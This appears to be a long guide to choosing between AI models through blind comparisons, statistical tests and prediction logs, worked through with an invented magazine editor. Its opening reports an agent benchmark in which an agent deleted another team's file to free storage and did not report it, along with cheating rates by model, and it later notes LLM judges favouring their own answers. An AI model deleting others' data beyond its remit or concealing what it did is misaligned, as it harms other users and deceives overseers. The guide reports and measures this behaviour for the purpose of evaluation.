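One such difference is how often models cheat when they work as agents, carrying out tasks on their own with software tools. Gray Swan, a safety-testing company, publishes the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up storage space and deleted a large file that another team was using, without reporting it. Someone who checked only the free space would have thought the agent had done well.

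| Model | Runs with cheating, December 2026 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Loyalty to a company is a poor guide here because scores for Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%. The smaller gaps between models are uncertain. For example, Faisal gives a plausible range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5's score of 4.1%. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private ones to AI developers.

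Users would be slow to discover such differences from personal experience. Suppose a user gives 20 tasks to each of two models, the first cheating at the rate measured for GPT-6.2 Astra and the second at the rate measured for Claude Fable 5.2, and can spot every case. The user has an 85% chance of seeing no cheating from the first model and a 43% chance of seeing none from the second. In practice, users will miss some cases, and they may encounter fewer if their ordinary tasks offer less opportunity to cheat than Gray Swan's scenarios.

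Factual errors can be just as hard to notice. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the Washington Post asked six popular chatbots to make voter guides for addresses in every US county. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) reports frequent errors in the more than 3,000 guides the newspaper analyzed. ChatGPT listed a Missouri Senate race that didn't exist, and Claude listed local politicians in Wyoming as candidates for federal office. A voter who needed the guide to learn what was on the ballot probably wouldn't have caught these mistakes.

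Many of the errors came from websites the chatbots cited, which also seemed to have been made with AI. A user who followed the link might have seen the mistake confirmed.

Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the lowest cheating rates in Gray Swan's tests, but both companies' chatbots made mistakes in the voter guides. Users therefore need a test of the kind of error that would hurt them, not just a model with a good reputation for reliability.

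In May 2026, Forum AI tested four chatbots with more than 3,100 questions about the news. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error.

The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI also found that the answers that looked most professional, with the strongest-looking citations, were the most likely to contain hidden errors. If that holds more widely, people who judge accuracy by polish will sometimes choose the less accurate answer. The invented editor has the same problem if model A changes a correct date in an article to a wrong one, because the sentence will read just as smoothly and the editor will find the mistake only by checking the date.

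## Running a blind comparison on your own tasks

None of the published comparisons covers editing magazine features, so the hypothetical editor has to test that with a blind comparison of both models' edits of the same passages. With 20 passages, this might take a day of the editor's time and a few hours of a colleague's.

### Why the tasks should be your own

Many people already try out models on their own tasks. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of 51 volunteers about this practice, which it calls "vibe-testing". It found that 82% had done it, most often by trying tasks from their own work or comparing answers side by side, and 86% had found that a model felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. Nearly all the volunteers were technical people recruited through social media posts, so the percentages may not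 apply to ordinary users. The researchers also collected 40 comparisons that people had published on YouTube, Reddit, blogs and news sites. In both the survey and the published comparisons, people personalized their requests and the qualities they looked for in the answers.

To test whether this tailoring can change the winner, Itzhak and colleagues had a language model reword standard programming problems for four imaginary users. One was a beginner, a student who used Python for statistics courses and needed clear, well-explained code. Other language models then compared two models' answers from each user's point of view. If only one answer worked, it won automatically. As a control, the researchers also reworded the problems without adding anything about the user.

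| Imaginary user | GPT-5.1's wins over GPT-4o, original wording | Personal wording | Neutral rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 9% | 94% | 8% |
| Intermediate learner | 16% | 77% | 19% |
| AI researcher | 63% | 97% | 70% |
| Advanced developer | 88% | 82% | 95% |

Anyone choosing a model for the beginner would have picked GPT-4o based on the original problems and GPT-5.1 based on the personal ones. Itzhak and colleagues noticed that GPT-5.1 often gave little beyond the solution. It probably lost on the original problems because they included no request for the explanation a beginner needs. Both models' code worked in 93% of the comparisons with the original wording, so the judges were mostly choosing between two correct answers. Personal wording didn't always matter this much. The larger of two Qwen models won 54% of the beginner's comparisons with either wording.

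LLM judges stood in for real users in this experiment. Six graduate students checked a small sample and agreed with the LLM judges 89% of the time on the original wording. Their check of the personal wording was inconclusive, so the evidence for the reversal comes from the LLM judges alone. One judge, GPT-5.1, was also a contestant, but the beginner's result hardly changed when the researchers left out such judges (14% and 93%). It is unknown how often a real person's favorite would change in this way. But using one's own requests takes little effort, and this experiment suggests that relying on other people's requests can lead someone to choose the wrong model.

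### The procedure

The order of the steps matters, because several of them prevent the editor from making a choice after seeing something that could influence it.

1. **Choose recent tasks by a rule.** The invented editor takes the 20 latest feature drafts to reach the magazine and uses random numbers to pick a passage of about 300 words from each. Without a rule, people tend to remember the tasks that their favorite model did well. The editor's old chats with model A would be a poor source too, because the editor may have learned to bring A only the drafts that suit it. Using passages cuts the reading from about 60,000 words of edits to 12,000, but it narrows the claim. The editor won't notice if a model would have cut something on page one that the ending needs.

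2. **Write down the criterion before seeing any edits.** The editor's criterion is which edit they would rather print, and any change to the author's meaning counts as a loss. If both edits change the meaning, the result is a tie. If neither does, the better edit is the one that needs less further work. Someone who decides on a criterion later can easily find one that favors the edit they already like. The editor also has to compare each edit with the original to catch any new errors. A program that highlights the changes makes this quicker.

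3. **Give both models the same instruction and context.** Each model gets the whole draft, with the passage marked. The instruction should mention everything the editor wants, since a model can lose simply because the request left something out. The editor's saved instructions might favor model A, because the editor has spent fourteen months adjusting them to it. So the editor writes a new half-page brief, of the kind a freelancer would get. The editor could instead spend equal time adjusting a separate brief for each model, which would show how good each can become but take much longer.

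4. **Decide whether memory is on.** With memory on, the editor would be comparing fourteen months of shared history with a few afternoons. That is a fair test of which assistant will be more useful tomorrow, but a poor test of which model edits better. Model A's memory might even include some of these drafts along with the editor's corrections. The editor turns memory off and treats the shared history as part of the claim about fit.

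5. **Have someone else collect the edits.** A colleague starts a new chat for each passage, saves the first edit from each model and notes the model's version and settings. A script could do this through the companies' APIs, but the editor's claim was about the assistants as the companies offer them, so the colleague uses the apps.

6. **Randomize left and right.** The colleague shuffles 20 cards, ten marked "A on the left" and ten marked "B on the left", and draws one for each passage. The edits then go to the editor with no names on them. People may favor whichever version they read first. Because each model is on the left ten times, an editor who always chose the left one would produce a draw. The colleague keeps the list of names and stays away during the judging, so as not to give anything away by accident.

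7. **Judge each pair, and allow ties.** An editor who has to choose between two equally good edits will choose at random, or perhaps pick the more familiar style. A short written reason for each choice will help later if the result is surprising.

8. **Guess which model made each edit, and only then look at the names.** The guesses are the only check on whether the comparison was really blind. They have to come first because people who have seen the answer easily believe that they knew it all along.

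### Reading the result and the guesses

Suppose the invented editor prefers A's edit for 11 passages and B's for six, and calls the other three ties. Without the ties, A won 11 of 17, or 65%. That is less than the eight in ten the editor predicted, and with so few passages, chance could explain A's lead. The editor's invented guesses were as follows:

| Editor's choice | Guessed the models correctly | Guessed wrongly |
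|---|---|---|
| A's edit (11 passages) | 10 | 1 |
| B's edit (6 passages) | 1 | 5 |
| Tie (3 passages) | 2 | 1 |

The editor guessed correctly for 13 of the 20 passages, compared with about ten expected from pure guessing. The editor may have done this without recognizing model A, by assuming that the better edit was A's, as they did in 15 of the 17 pairs with a winner. Someone who couldn't tell the models apart but always made that assumption would be right about the 11 passages that A won and about half of the three ties, for a total of 12 or 13 correct guesses.

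These guesses are therefore little evidence that the editor recognized either model. They do suggest that the editor expects good edits to come from A, since B wrote five of the edits that the editor preferred and credited to A.

The passages that B won are the most useful for checking the blinding, because an editor who simply assumed that A is better would guess wrong on them. If the editor had identified the models correctly in all six, the comparison probably wouldn't have been blind. A colleague who had never used either model could then judge the same pairs.

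### How a blind comparison can fail

The most obvious risk is that the user will recognize a model's style, but some clues are easy to remove. According to Desai and colleagues, the models that identified texts in their study associated GPT models with curly quotation marks and no comma before "and" in a list, Claude with spaces around dashes, and Gemini with a mix of curly and straight quotation marks. A script can standardize all of these. The colleague should also delete any introduction, such as "Certainly! Here's the edited passage." In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun and colleagues found that a classifier could identify the right model about half the time from only the first word or part of a word.

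Removing the formatting leaves other clues to which model wrote a text. When Sun and colleagues told four models to answer in plain text, their classifier's accuracy at telling the models apart fell only from 96% to 91%. A limit of 100 words reduced it to 93%. But the classifier had learned from thousands of examples and probably noticed patterns a person would miss. An edited article also consists mostly of the author's own words, so it should reveal less about the model than a text the model wrote from scratch.

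Removing style may remove what the user values. A student may prefer a model because it sets out its explanations in numbered steps, and a test in plain text would take away the reason for that preference. The anonymous website that compared GPT-4o with GPT-5 had this problem. But leaving the formatting in can reveal which model wrote a response or sway the user's choice, as it sways votes on Arena.

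A reasonable compromise is to remove only what the user would remove before using the answer. The editor's magazine has its own punctuation rules, so standardizing punctuation loses nothing. Word choice and sentence rhythm have to stay, even if they reveal which model wrote the answer, because they are a large part of an editor's work. Someone who is unsure can run the comparison both with and without formatting. If model A wins only with formatting, the user may like how it presents answers and could ask model B to present them the same way.

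Anyone who watches the answers appear may also recognize a model by its speed. A user who guesses well in live sessions but badly with saved answers is probably relying on speed. Speed can still be a good reason to choose a model, so the colleague can record the waiting times for the editor to consider separately.

Hiding the models' names doesn't correct for a biased choice of prompts. One warning sign is that a model wins clearly on tasks the user picked but not on tasks chosen by a rule. Favorite test prompts, which some of Itzhak's respondents reuse for every new model, are especially risky. If a user chose their current model because it did well on a certain prompt, that prompt is likely to favor it again.

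A model can also win or lose a passage by luck, because it gives a different answer each time. Sun and colleagues measured the word overlap between two answers to the same prompt, on a scale where identical answers score 1. Answers from different models averaged 0.50, and two answers from the same model averaged only 0.66. To see how much this matters, the colleague can collect a second pair of edits for five of the passages. If the editor's preferred model changes for two or three of them, the result for any single passage is unreliable. The total for 20 passages is more reliable because good and bad luck partly cancel out. Both models should get the same number of attempts, so an editor who normally asks for three versions and keeps the best should do that with each.

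### Using a language model as the judge

The editor might save time by asking an LLM judge to choose between the edits. The judge shouldn't see the models' names, because they can change its verdict considerably. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude each wrote blog posts for ten titles and then judged all 30 posts. With no names attached, Gemini chose its own post as the best 45% of the time. That fell to 11% when the posts had the correct names, and was 51% when Gemini's posts carried Claude's name. False names changed the share of votes by up to 50 percentage points and ratings of particular qualities by up to 12. Ten titles are too few for precise figures, and newer models may behave differently.

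Language models may even be more easily influenced by names than people are. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), people and language models chose between passages by GPT-4 and translated passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau, sometimes with the authorship labels swapped. Both groups favored passages labeled as human-written, but the bias was about 2.5 times as large among the language models.

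Hiding the names isn't enough, however, because LLM judges favor their own answers even without them. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practicing doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing who had written them. A model may rank its own answer highly because the answer is good, so the researchers compared its ranking with the other judges' rankings of the same answer:

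self-preference = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model that wrote the answer.

If the other judges rank an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it second, the self-preference is two places. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. The bias was largest for GPT-5.6 Sol, at 2.94 places, and smallest for Qwen3.8-27B, at 0.32. It was about the same when the researchers gave the judges no list of criteria.

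Showing the names reduced the average self-preference by only 0.09 places. This doesn't contradict the study by Saraf and colleagues, because Ansari and colleagues used only correct names and measured whether judges favored themselves. Their result doesn't show that a false or prestigious name would be harmless. They also haven't finished comparing the judges' rankings with those of doctors, so some models may have been right about their own answers and the other judges wrong.

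The editor should at least use a judge from a company that made neither A nor B, and preferably judges from several companies, as Ansari and colleagues recommend. Each judge should see every pair in both orders, and the editor can count a changed verdict as a tie. Length is also a problem because, in Ansari's study, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places better on average, and some of the extra length may have been padding. Before relying on a judge for more passages, the editor can check whether its verdicts match the editor's own 20.

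### What short tests miss

The strongest objection to this kind of test is that an afternoon with 20 passages can't show what a model is like to work with for months. Longer trials give this some support. Kirk and colleagues concluded from their four-week trial that short-term preferences overestimate how much people will approve of warm models later. But in the study by Akbulut and colleagues, opinions of the chatbot's usefulness rose over the five days. A short test may therefore overrate a model that is immediately charming and underrate one that takes time to learn.

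People have made the same objection to cola taste tests. Pepsi's advertising in the 1970s and 1980s showed people choosing Pepsi over Coke without knowing which was which. Yglesias (2013), in *Sweet Sorrow*, argues that Pepsi won because it is sweeter, which is pleasant in a sip but less so in a whole can. Freaky Trigger's *how to rig a taste test* (2007) imagines a market research company with both Pepsi and Coke as clients. The company serves sips in Pepsi's test and small glasses in Coke's, so each client wins a fair blind test.

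In April 1985, Coca-Cola replaced its original drink with a new formula that people had preferred in taste tests involving nearly 200,000 consumers. Thousands of customers protested, and the company brought the old formula back after 79 days. Yglesias blames the failure on the small sips used in the tests. According to *New Coke*, the company's own history, the tests didn't show the bond people felt with the original. Yglesias objects that branding can't explain the failure, because New Coke had the same advertising. But customers knew the company had taken the original away, and they could miss it even if they liked the new taste.

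The two explanations have different consequences for the hypothetical editor. If 20 passages are too short a trial, like a sip of a drink, the comparison may give the wrong answer about which model edits better, and the editor needs to run a longer one. If the editor is attached to model A, the comparison can be right about the editing and the editor can still have a good reason to miss A.

Longer use doesn't always change which product people prefer. *The Effect of Sugar-Free Versus Sugar-Sweetened Beverages on Satiety, Liking and Wanting* reports an 18-month trial in which neither the children nor the researchers knew which drink each child was getting. On a five-point scale, the children's liking fell by more than a point for both kinds. They liked the sugary drinks more by 0.4 points at the start and 0.2 at the end, a change that could be due to chance. A taste for drinks may develop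 differently from a working relationship with a model, but the trial shows that researchers can keep a comparison blind for 18 months.

The editor's fourteen months with model A aren't necessarily better evidence than a short blind test, because the editor knew throughout that the model was A. A 2004 study of colas by Samuel McClure and colleagues suggests why this matters. Live Science's *Cola Wars Fought in the Brain* reports that the 67 volunteers chose Coke and Pepsi equally often when they didn't know which was which. (Yglesias says that most preferred Pepsi, but The Independent quotes the paper as reporting an equal split.) The volunteers' blind choices also didn't significantly match the cola they had said they preferred, according to *Extrinsic Factors Underlying Food Valuation in the Human Brain*, a review of research on food choices.

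The researchers then offered people two cups of Coke, only one of which had a label. Lowenberg (2008), in *Neuro-Cola*, a report on a talk by McClure, says people preferred the labeled cup 73% of the time. A Pepsi label had no such effect. Both cups contained the same drink, so sweetness can't explain the result. If a name can change how a drink seems to taste, the editor could still have a mistaken first impression of model A after using it under its own name for fourteen months.

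The editor can repeat this experiment with a colleague's help. For each of ten new passages, the colleague collects two edits from model A, puts A's name on one at random, and tells the editor that the other could be from either model. If the editor chooses the named edit nine times, the name is probably influencing the editor's judgment.

Using the models blind for several weeks partly answers the objection about short tests. The colleague sets up a plain chat window that sends the editor's requests to one model for a week at a time, without showing its name. Over four weeks, each model gets one of the first two weeks and one of the last two, in random order, and starts each week with no memory. Every Friday the editor records how many edits needed no further work, how pleasant the week was, and which model they think they were using.

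This would show whether the editor tires of a model's manner or gets better at using it, which 20 passages can't show. But a week of use gives the editor many more clues to which model it is than a 300-word edit does, so the editor is more likely to recognize it. The drafts will also be worse in some weeks than in others. Using the chat window leaves the companies' own apps untested, and a month is still much shorter than the time the editor has spent with A. If the editor can't tell the models apart after four weeks and likes both equally, the editor could still argue that A's advantages take longer to appear, but would need to say what they are and when they should appear.

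## How many comparisons are enough

The invented editor's blind comparison ended with 11 wins for model A, six for model B and three ties. Chance alone often produces a lead like that. Even if the editor liked both models' edits equally, 20 passages would split exactly ten to ten only 18% of the time. In the best case for model A, the editor would have been unable to call a tie and would have picked A all three times, so A would have won 14 to 6.

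### The sign test

If the editor has no real preference, each choice is like the toss of a fair coin, and three passages can turn out in eight equally likely ways. A wins all three in one of these, and B does in another. One model will therefore win all three 25% of the time even without a real preference, so three straight wins are very weak evidence of one.

Twenty passages can turn out in 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, ways. The number of these in which A wins exactly *k* passages is

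20! / (*k*! × (20 − *k*)!),

which comes to 38,760 when *k* is 14. The sign test adds up all the outcomes at least as uneven as the one observed. A wins 14 or more passages in 60,460 of them, and B does in another 60,460. Together they make up 11.5% of the total, so the p-value is 0.115. For a result of 15 to 5 it is 0.041.

Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. This is only a convention, and a single passage separates 14 to 6 from 15 to 5, so it would be silly to dismiss the first result and treat the second as proof. The p-value is how often a result this lopsided would turn up if the editor had no preference, not the probability that the models are equally good.

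The same arithmetic applies to the editor's prediction that A would win about eight drafts in ten. If A's true win rate were 80%, A would still win 14 or fewer of 20 passages about 20% of the time. So a 14 to 6 result is compatible with both the editor's prediction and no preference.

### What to do with ties

The editor called three ties, and the p-value depends on how you count them. Dropping them leaves 11 wins out of 17, with a p-value of 0.33. *The sign test for paired data* describes a stricter method that counts ties against the claim being tested. A would then have 11 wins out of 20, with a p-value of 0.82.

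Dropping ties is reasonable if the question is which model wins when there is a winner. Wilson Lee (2026) also drops them in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, but calls this a best case, because ties don't show which model is preferred and including them can only make a difference harder to detect. The claim that A wins eight drafts in ten is about all the drafts, so the ties have to stay in the total, and A's share is then 55%. The editor should decide whether to drop ties before seeing the models' names.

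### A probability that A is better

Most people would rather know how likely it is that A is better. Bayesian statistics can give that probability, but it requires a prior, which describes what seemed plausible before the test. The simplest is a uniform prior, which treats every win rate for A from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After 14 wins and 6 losses, the plausibility of a win rate θ is proportional to θ¹⁴(1 − θ)⁶. The average of this distribution is (14 + 1)/(20 + 2), or about 0.68, and the probability that A's win rate is above one half is 96%.

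The 0.68 estimates how often the editor would prefer A's edit, and the 0.96 is the probability that the editor would prefer it more than half the time. Under the same distribution, A's true win rate has a 95% probability of lying between 48% and 85%.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends this method for small tests because the usual formula for error bars tends to make them too narrow. For a result of 20 to 0, the usual formula gives a win rate of exactly 100% with no uncertainty, while the Bayesian range is 84% to nearly 100%.

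The same 20 choices give a p-value of 0.115, which sounds like failure, and a probability of 0.96, which sounds like near certainty. Most of the gap comes from which results each calculation counts. The p-value includes large leads for B as well as for A, and leaving out B's leads halves it to 0.058. The sign test also counts the full probability of a result of exactly 14 to 6, while the Bayesian calculation with a uniform prior in effect counts half of it. Making that change lowers the figure to 0.039, and subtracting it from 1 gives 0.96. *Illustrating Bayesian Indices of Effect Existence and Practical Significance in Anesthesiology Trials* gives the general rule that a two-sided p-value is roughly twice the probability that the effect goes the other way.

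The p-value needs no prior, so it is more useful for persuading a colleague who doubts that A is better. Here it shows that chance could still explain the result. The 0.96 is more useful for deciding which model to open tomorrow, but it depends on the prior. The uniform prior treats a 95% win rate as just as likely as 55%, which is generous because leading models are often close. If the editor instead started with the equivalent of nine earlier wins for each model, A's estimated win rate would be 0.60 and the probability that A is better would be 0.90.

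The 0.96 also assumes that exact equality isn't a serious possibility, a condition that the statistician Harold Jeffreys set out in a passage quoted in *History and nature of the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox*. That assumption is fair for models from two companies, but not for the experiment in which both edits come from model A and only one has A's name on it, because the name might have no effect. If the editor picks the named edit nine times out of ten, a uniform prior gives a probability of more than 99% that the name helps. Someone who began with even odds that the name has no effect would still give that a 10% chance after seeing the same result.

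### How many passages it takes to find a difference

Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect a difference of a given size. If δ is the gap between A's true win rate and one half, Lee's formula for the number of comparisons needed is roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)² / 4δ².

The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms, and the 0.84 comes from wanting an 80% chance of detecting the gap. Because δ is squared, a gap half as large takes four times as many comparisons. The first column of figures below comes from a slightly more precise version of the formula.

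| A's true win rate | Comparisons needed for 80% power | Chance that 20 comparisons give a significant win for A | Chance that the model ahead after 20 is A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 | 80% | over 99% |
| 70% | 47 | 42% | 97% |
| 60% | 194 | 13% | 81% |

(The last column settles a ten-to-ten draw by tossing a coin.)

If 20 passages take the editor a day, 194 would take nearly ten days. A small personal test can detect only large differences. Even researchers with far more data have trouble confirming small ones. Lee looked at 34 pairs of models that had each received at least 200 decisive votes on Chatbot Arena. In six of the pairs, the win rate was between 40% and 60%, and confirming a typical lead among those six with 90% power would take about 500 votes. Ansari and colleagues planned for about 114 observations to detect a 65% win rate with the same power, and they had 620 questions,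 far more than they needed.

A near-even result therefore doesn't show that two models are equal. Lee warns that inconclusive comparisons often had too few judgments. After a ten-to-ten draw, A's true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 70%. But that range excludes the editor's eight in ten, and it often means the choice matters little for this task. If the true rate is 60% and the editor picks B, the editor gets the less preferred edit 60% of the time instead of 40%, and in many of those cases may find the two edits hard to tell apart.

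Choosing a model also takes less evidence than claiming that it is better, as the last column of the table shows. With a true rate of 60%, the editor has only a 13% chance of a significant result, but someone who goes with the leader will pick the right model 81% of the time. In medicine, *Smaller clinical trials for decision making* cut down the data from a completed trial and found that statistical significance tended to disappear, while the economic case for adopting the treatment hardly changed. So if switching takes no time or money, 14 to 6 is a good reason to use A. The editor estimates that moving to B would take two days of rebuilding, so the same lead for B would be less persuasive.

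Catching rare, serious mistakes takes a larger sample, as it did with cheating agents. If a model introduces a false date into one passage in 20, there is a 36% chance that 20 passages will contain no false dates, and the editor would have to check many more.

### Surge's result, recalculated

In Surge's blind test, evaluators preferred GPT-4o in 48% of 850 conversations and GPT-5 in 43%. The calculation here is not the company's own. Those percentages come to roughly 408 wins for GPT-4o and 366 for GPT-5, without the ties. With so many comparisons, it is easier to divide the lead by the square root of the number of decisive judgments:

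(408 − 366) / √774 ≈ 1.51.

Chance alone would produce a lead at least this large for either model about 13% of the time, or 14% by the exact sign test. The published percentages are rounded, but the p-value stays above 0.05 even with the unrounded values most favorable to GPT-4o.

The p-value should probably be higher still, because 490 people judged the 850 conversations. Two judgments by the same person are not fully independent, since someone who dislikes GPT-5's tone in one conversation will probably dislike it in the next. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), a study of personalized assistants, dealt with this by treating each of its 34 participants, rather than each choice, as one observation in its power calculation. Surge's article doesn't give the data needed for a proper correction. If judgments by the same evaluator had a correlation of 0.3, which is only a guess, the p-value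 would rise to about 0.17.

Surge AI's statement that evaluators "slightly preferred" GPT-4o fits these figures much better than its later phrase, "clear preference". A Bayesian analysis with a uniform prior gives about a 93% probability that such evaluators prefer GPT-4o more often than not, so it is still the better guess. But its win rate among decisive judgments probably lies between 49% and 56%. The study is large enough to rule out a big advantage for either model, which 20 passages could not do. Confirming a lead as small as the one it found would take around 2,700 decisive judgments.

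The editor's 20 passages also come from one person, but that matters less because the claim is only about what this editor would print. Taking five passages from each of four drafts would be a problem, because those 20 could contain much less information than 20 from different drafts. Bowyer and colleagues give the example of reading tests with several questions about one text. If the text is easy for a model, the model will do well on all the questions.

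### Stopping when one model is ahead

An editor who is tired of reading, or pleased with the results so far, may want to stop early. The worst rule is to stop as soon as the favorite, A, leads, because even if the models are equally good, A will be ahead at some point in the first 20 passages 82% of the time.

Testing after every comparison and stopping as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05 makes it more likely that a winner emerges by chance. Six wins to none already gives a p-value of 0.031. Ludbrook (2003), in *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation*, reproduces calculations showing that testing after every pair raises the false alarm rate from 5% to 10.7% by 20 pairs and 17.1% by 50. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, simulated a similar habit in experiments that compare two groups. Simulated researchers who began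 with ten people per group and tested again after each addition, up to 50, found a nonexistent effect 22% of the time.

Adding more passages after a disappointing result is a milder form of the same mistake. In another of their simulations, researchers collected 20 observations per group and added ten more if the result wasn't significant. This raised the false alarm rate from 5% to 7.7%. An editor who gets 14 to 6 and wants a firmer answer can treat the first 20 passages as a pilot. Since A won 70% of them, the editor would plan a new test of about 47 passages and count only the new results.

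The editor can also use a valid rule for stopping early. In *Simple Sequential A/B Testing*, Miller (2015) suggests fixing a maximum number of comparisons, *N*, and stopping before then only if one side gets ahead by 2.25√*N*. For 20 passages, that lead rounds to ten, so the editor could stop at 10 to 0, 11 to 1 or 12 to 2. If neither side leads by ten before the passages run out, the editor declares no winner.

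The rule can be checked with coin tosses. Switching the result of every toss after A first leads by ten pairs each sequence in which A then finishes less than ten ahead with an equally likely one in which A finishes more than ten ahead. The chance that A ever leads by ten is therefore the chance that it finishes at least ten ahead (2.07%) plus the chance that it finishes more than ten ahead (0.59%). Doubling this to include B gives 5.3%, slightly over the usual limit. Letting the editor stop early has almost no downside here, since a final score of 15 to 5 is a lead of ten and would have been the minimum for significance anyway.

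Someone who doesn't want to fix a maximum can use a betting method, which *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026) builds into a system for ranking models. In a simple version, the editor starts with an imaginary stake of 1 on A. Each win for A multiplies it by 1.4 and each loss by 0.6. If the models are equal, the average multiplier is 1, so the stake has no tendency to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. A second stake does the same for B. The editor can check the stakes after every passage and continue as long as they like, but the standard is stricter. The stake on A is 5.2 after 14 wins and 6 losses, 12 after 15 to 5, and passes 20 only at 16 to 4.

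Some Bayesians reject stopping rules altogether. When Peter Armitage published a book on such rules for medical trials, the statistician Frank Anscombe called the subject "a hoax", because he thought conclusions should depend on what happened and not on what might have happened. In *The evolution of ways of deciding when clinical trials should stop recruiting*, Armitage (2013) recalls the dispute and one answer given at the time, that researchers' prior beliefs are usually too vague to put into numbers.

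Anscombe was right that the Bayesian figure for 14 to 6 is 0.96 regardless of why the editor stopped there. But that figure is only as trustworthy as the prior, and an editor who has been loyal to A for fourteen months is badly placed to choose one. A stopping rule fixed in advance protects against this and doesn't require anyone to agree on how good A seemed beforehand.

### Testing many tasks and reporting one

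Suppose the editor also tests headlines, captions, summaries and letters to contributors, with 20 comparisons for each. If A and B are equally good at everything, each test has a 4.1% chance of a significant result, and there is a 19% chance that at least one of the five tests produces one. If the captions test does, the editor could truthfully tell colleagues that A did significantly better or worse at captions, without mentioning the other four tests.

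Simmons and colleagues used such selection, with real participants and standard methods, to reach the impossible result that listening to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" made students nearly a year and a half younger. In their simulations, combining four common kinds of flexibility, including choosing among outcomes and deciding when to stop collecting data, produced false alarms 61% of the time.

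The simplest protection is to name the main task beforehand and report every result. If all five tasks matter equally, the editor can require a p-value below 0.01 for each, which means at least 17 wins in 20 comparisons. The same caution applies to scoring one set of edits for clarity, tone, concision and fidelity, then reporting only those on which A won. An unexpected win at captions is still a reason to run a new test on captions.

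### Testing the guesses

The sign test also works for the editor's guesses about which model wrote which edit. The editor was right for 13 of the 20 passages, which gives a p-value of 0.26. This doesn't prove that the comparison was blind, because if the editor could identify the models 70% of the time, a test with 20 guesses would fail to detect it more than half the time.

Clinical researchers often score guesses with the Bang index. For simple guesses, it is twice the share of correct ones, minus 1, so it is 0 for pure guessing and 1 if every guess is right. The editor's habit of crediting A with the good edits gives an index of 0.82 for the passages that A won and −0.67 for those that B won. Drug trials calculate the index by treatment group, not by winner, but a similar pattern can appear there. *Between-group differences in resting-state functional connectivity within the brain's extended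 triple-network*, a report on a chiropractic trial, attributes the pattern to "wishful thinking", people's tendency to believe they got the real treatment whether or not they did.

### What each result supports

These conclusions apply to 20 blind comparisons on one task, with no ties and with the number of passages fixed in advance. If B leads, the same conclusions hold with A and B swapped.

| Wins for A and B | p-value | Plausible range for A's true win rate | Warranted conclusion |
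|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 10 | 1.00 | 30–70% | Neither model is far ahead. Choose by price, speed or enjoyment. |
| 12 to 8 | 0.50 | 38–78% | A is a slightly better bet, but this is no basis for telling others that it is better. |
| 14 to 6 | 0.12 | 48–85% | A is a sensible choice if choosing it costs little. Run a larger test before making a public claim or an expensive switch. |
| 15 to 5 | 0.04 | 53–89% | A is probably better at this task by this criterion, by an uncertain amount. |
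| 17 to 3 | 0.003 | 64–95% | A is better at this task by this criterion, and probably by a wide margin. |

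## Keeping a log of predictions and results

The hypothetical editor can log ordinary work to learn how well each model edits a whole feature, and whether an edit that looked clean contained a mistake that a reader reported three weeks after publication. The blind test of short passages couldn't show either. The editor can also write down beforehand how likely each edit is to succeed, then compare those predictions with the results to see how far to trust their confidence in model A.

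The main weakness of a log is that the editor knows which model did the work, and people's expectations of a model affect how they rate it. The editor should therefore record things that leave little room for opinion, such as minutes spent on corrections.

### What to record

One line per edit is enough.

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Date | March 3 |
| Model version and settings | Model A, version 4.1, longest thinking time, memory on |
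| Task | Profile, 2,100 words, about three hours' work by hand |
| Predicted chance of success | 80% |
| Time taken | 50 minutes, including 25 of corrections |
| Outcome | Failure |
| Errors found later | One wrong date, reported March 19 |

The editor decides what counts as success before making the first entry. Here, an edit succeeds if it needs no rework, meaning the editor doesn't ask for another edit or spend more than ten minutes correcting this one. The edit in the table failed by that rule, regardless of how much the editor liked it.

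The date matters because a provider can update a model without changing its name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which Kirgis and colleagues ran the same test on ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, without any change in the model's API name. The two tests gave opposite answers on whether the model was more often harmful or helpful in long conversations. A user who has recorded dates can at least compare them with the company's release notes.

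The count of later errors needs a cutoff, such as 30 days after publication. Without one, readers will have had months to find mistakes in the oldest edits and only days to find them in the newest, so the model will seem to be improving.

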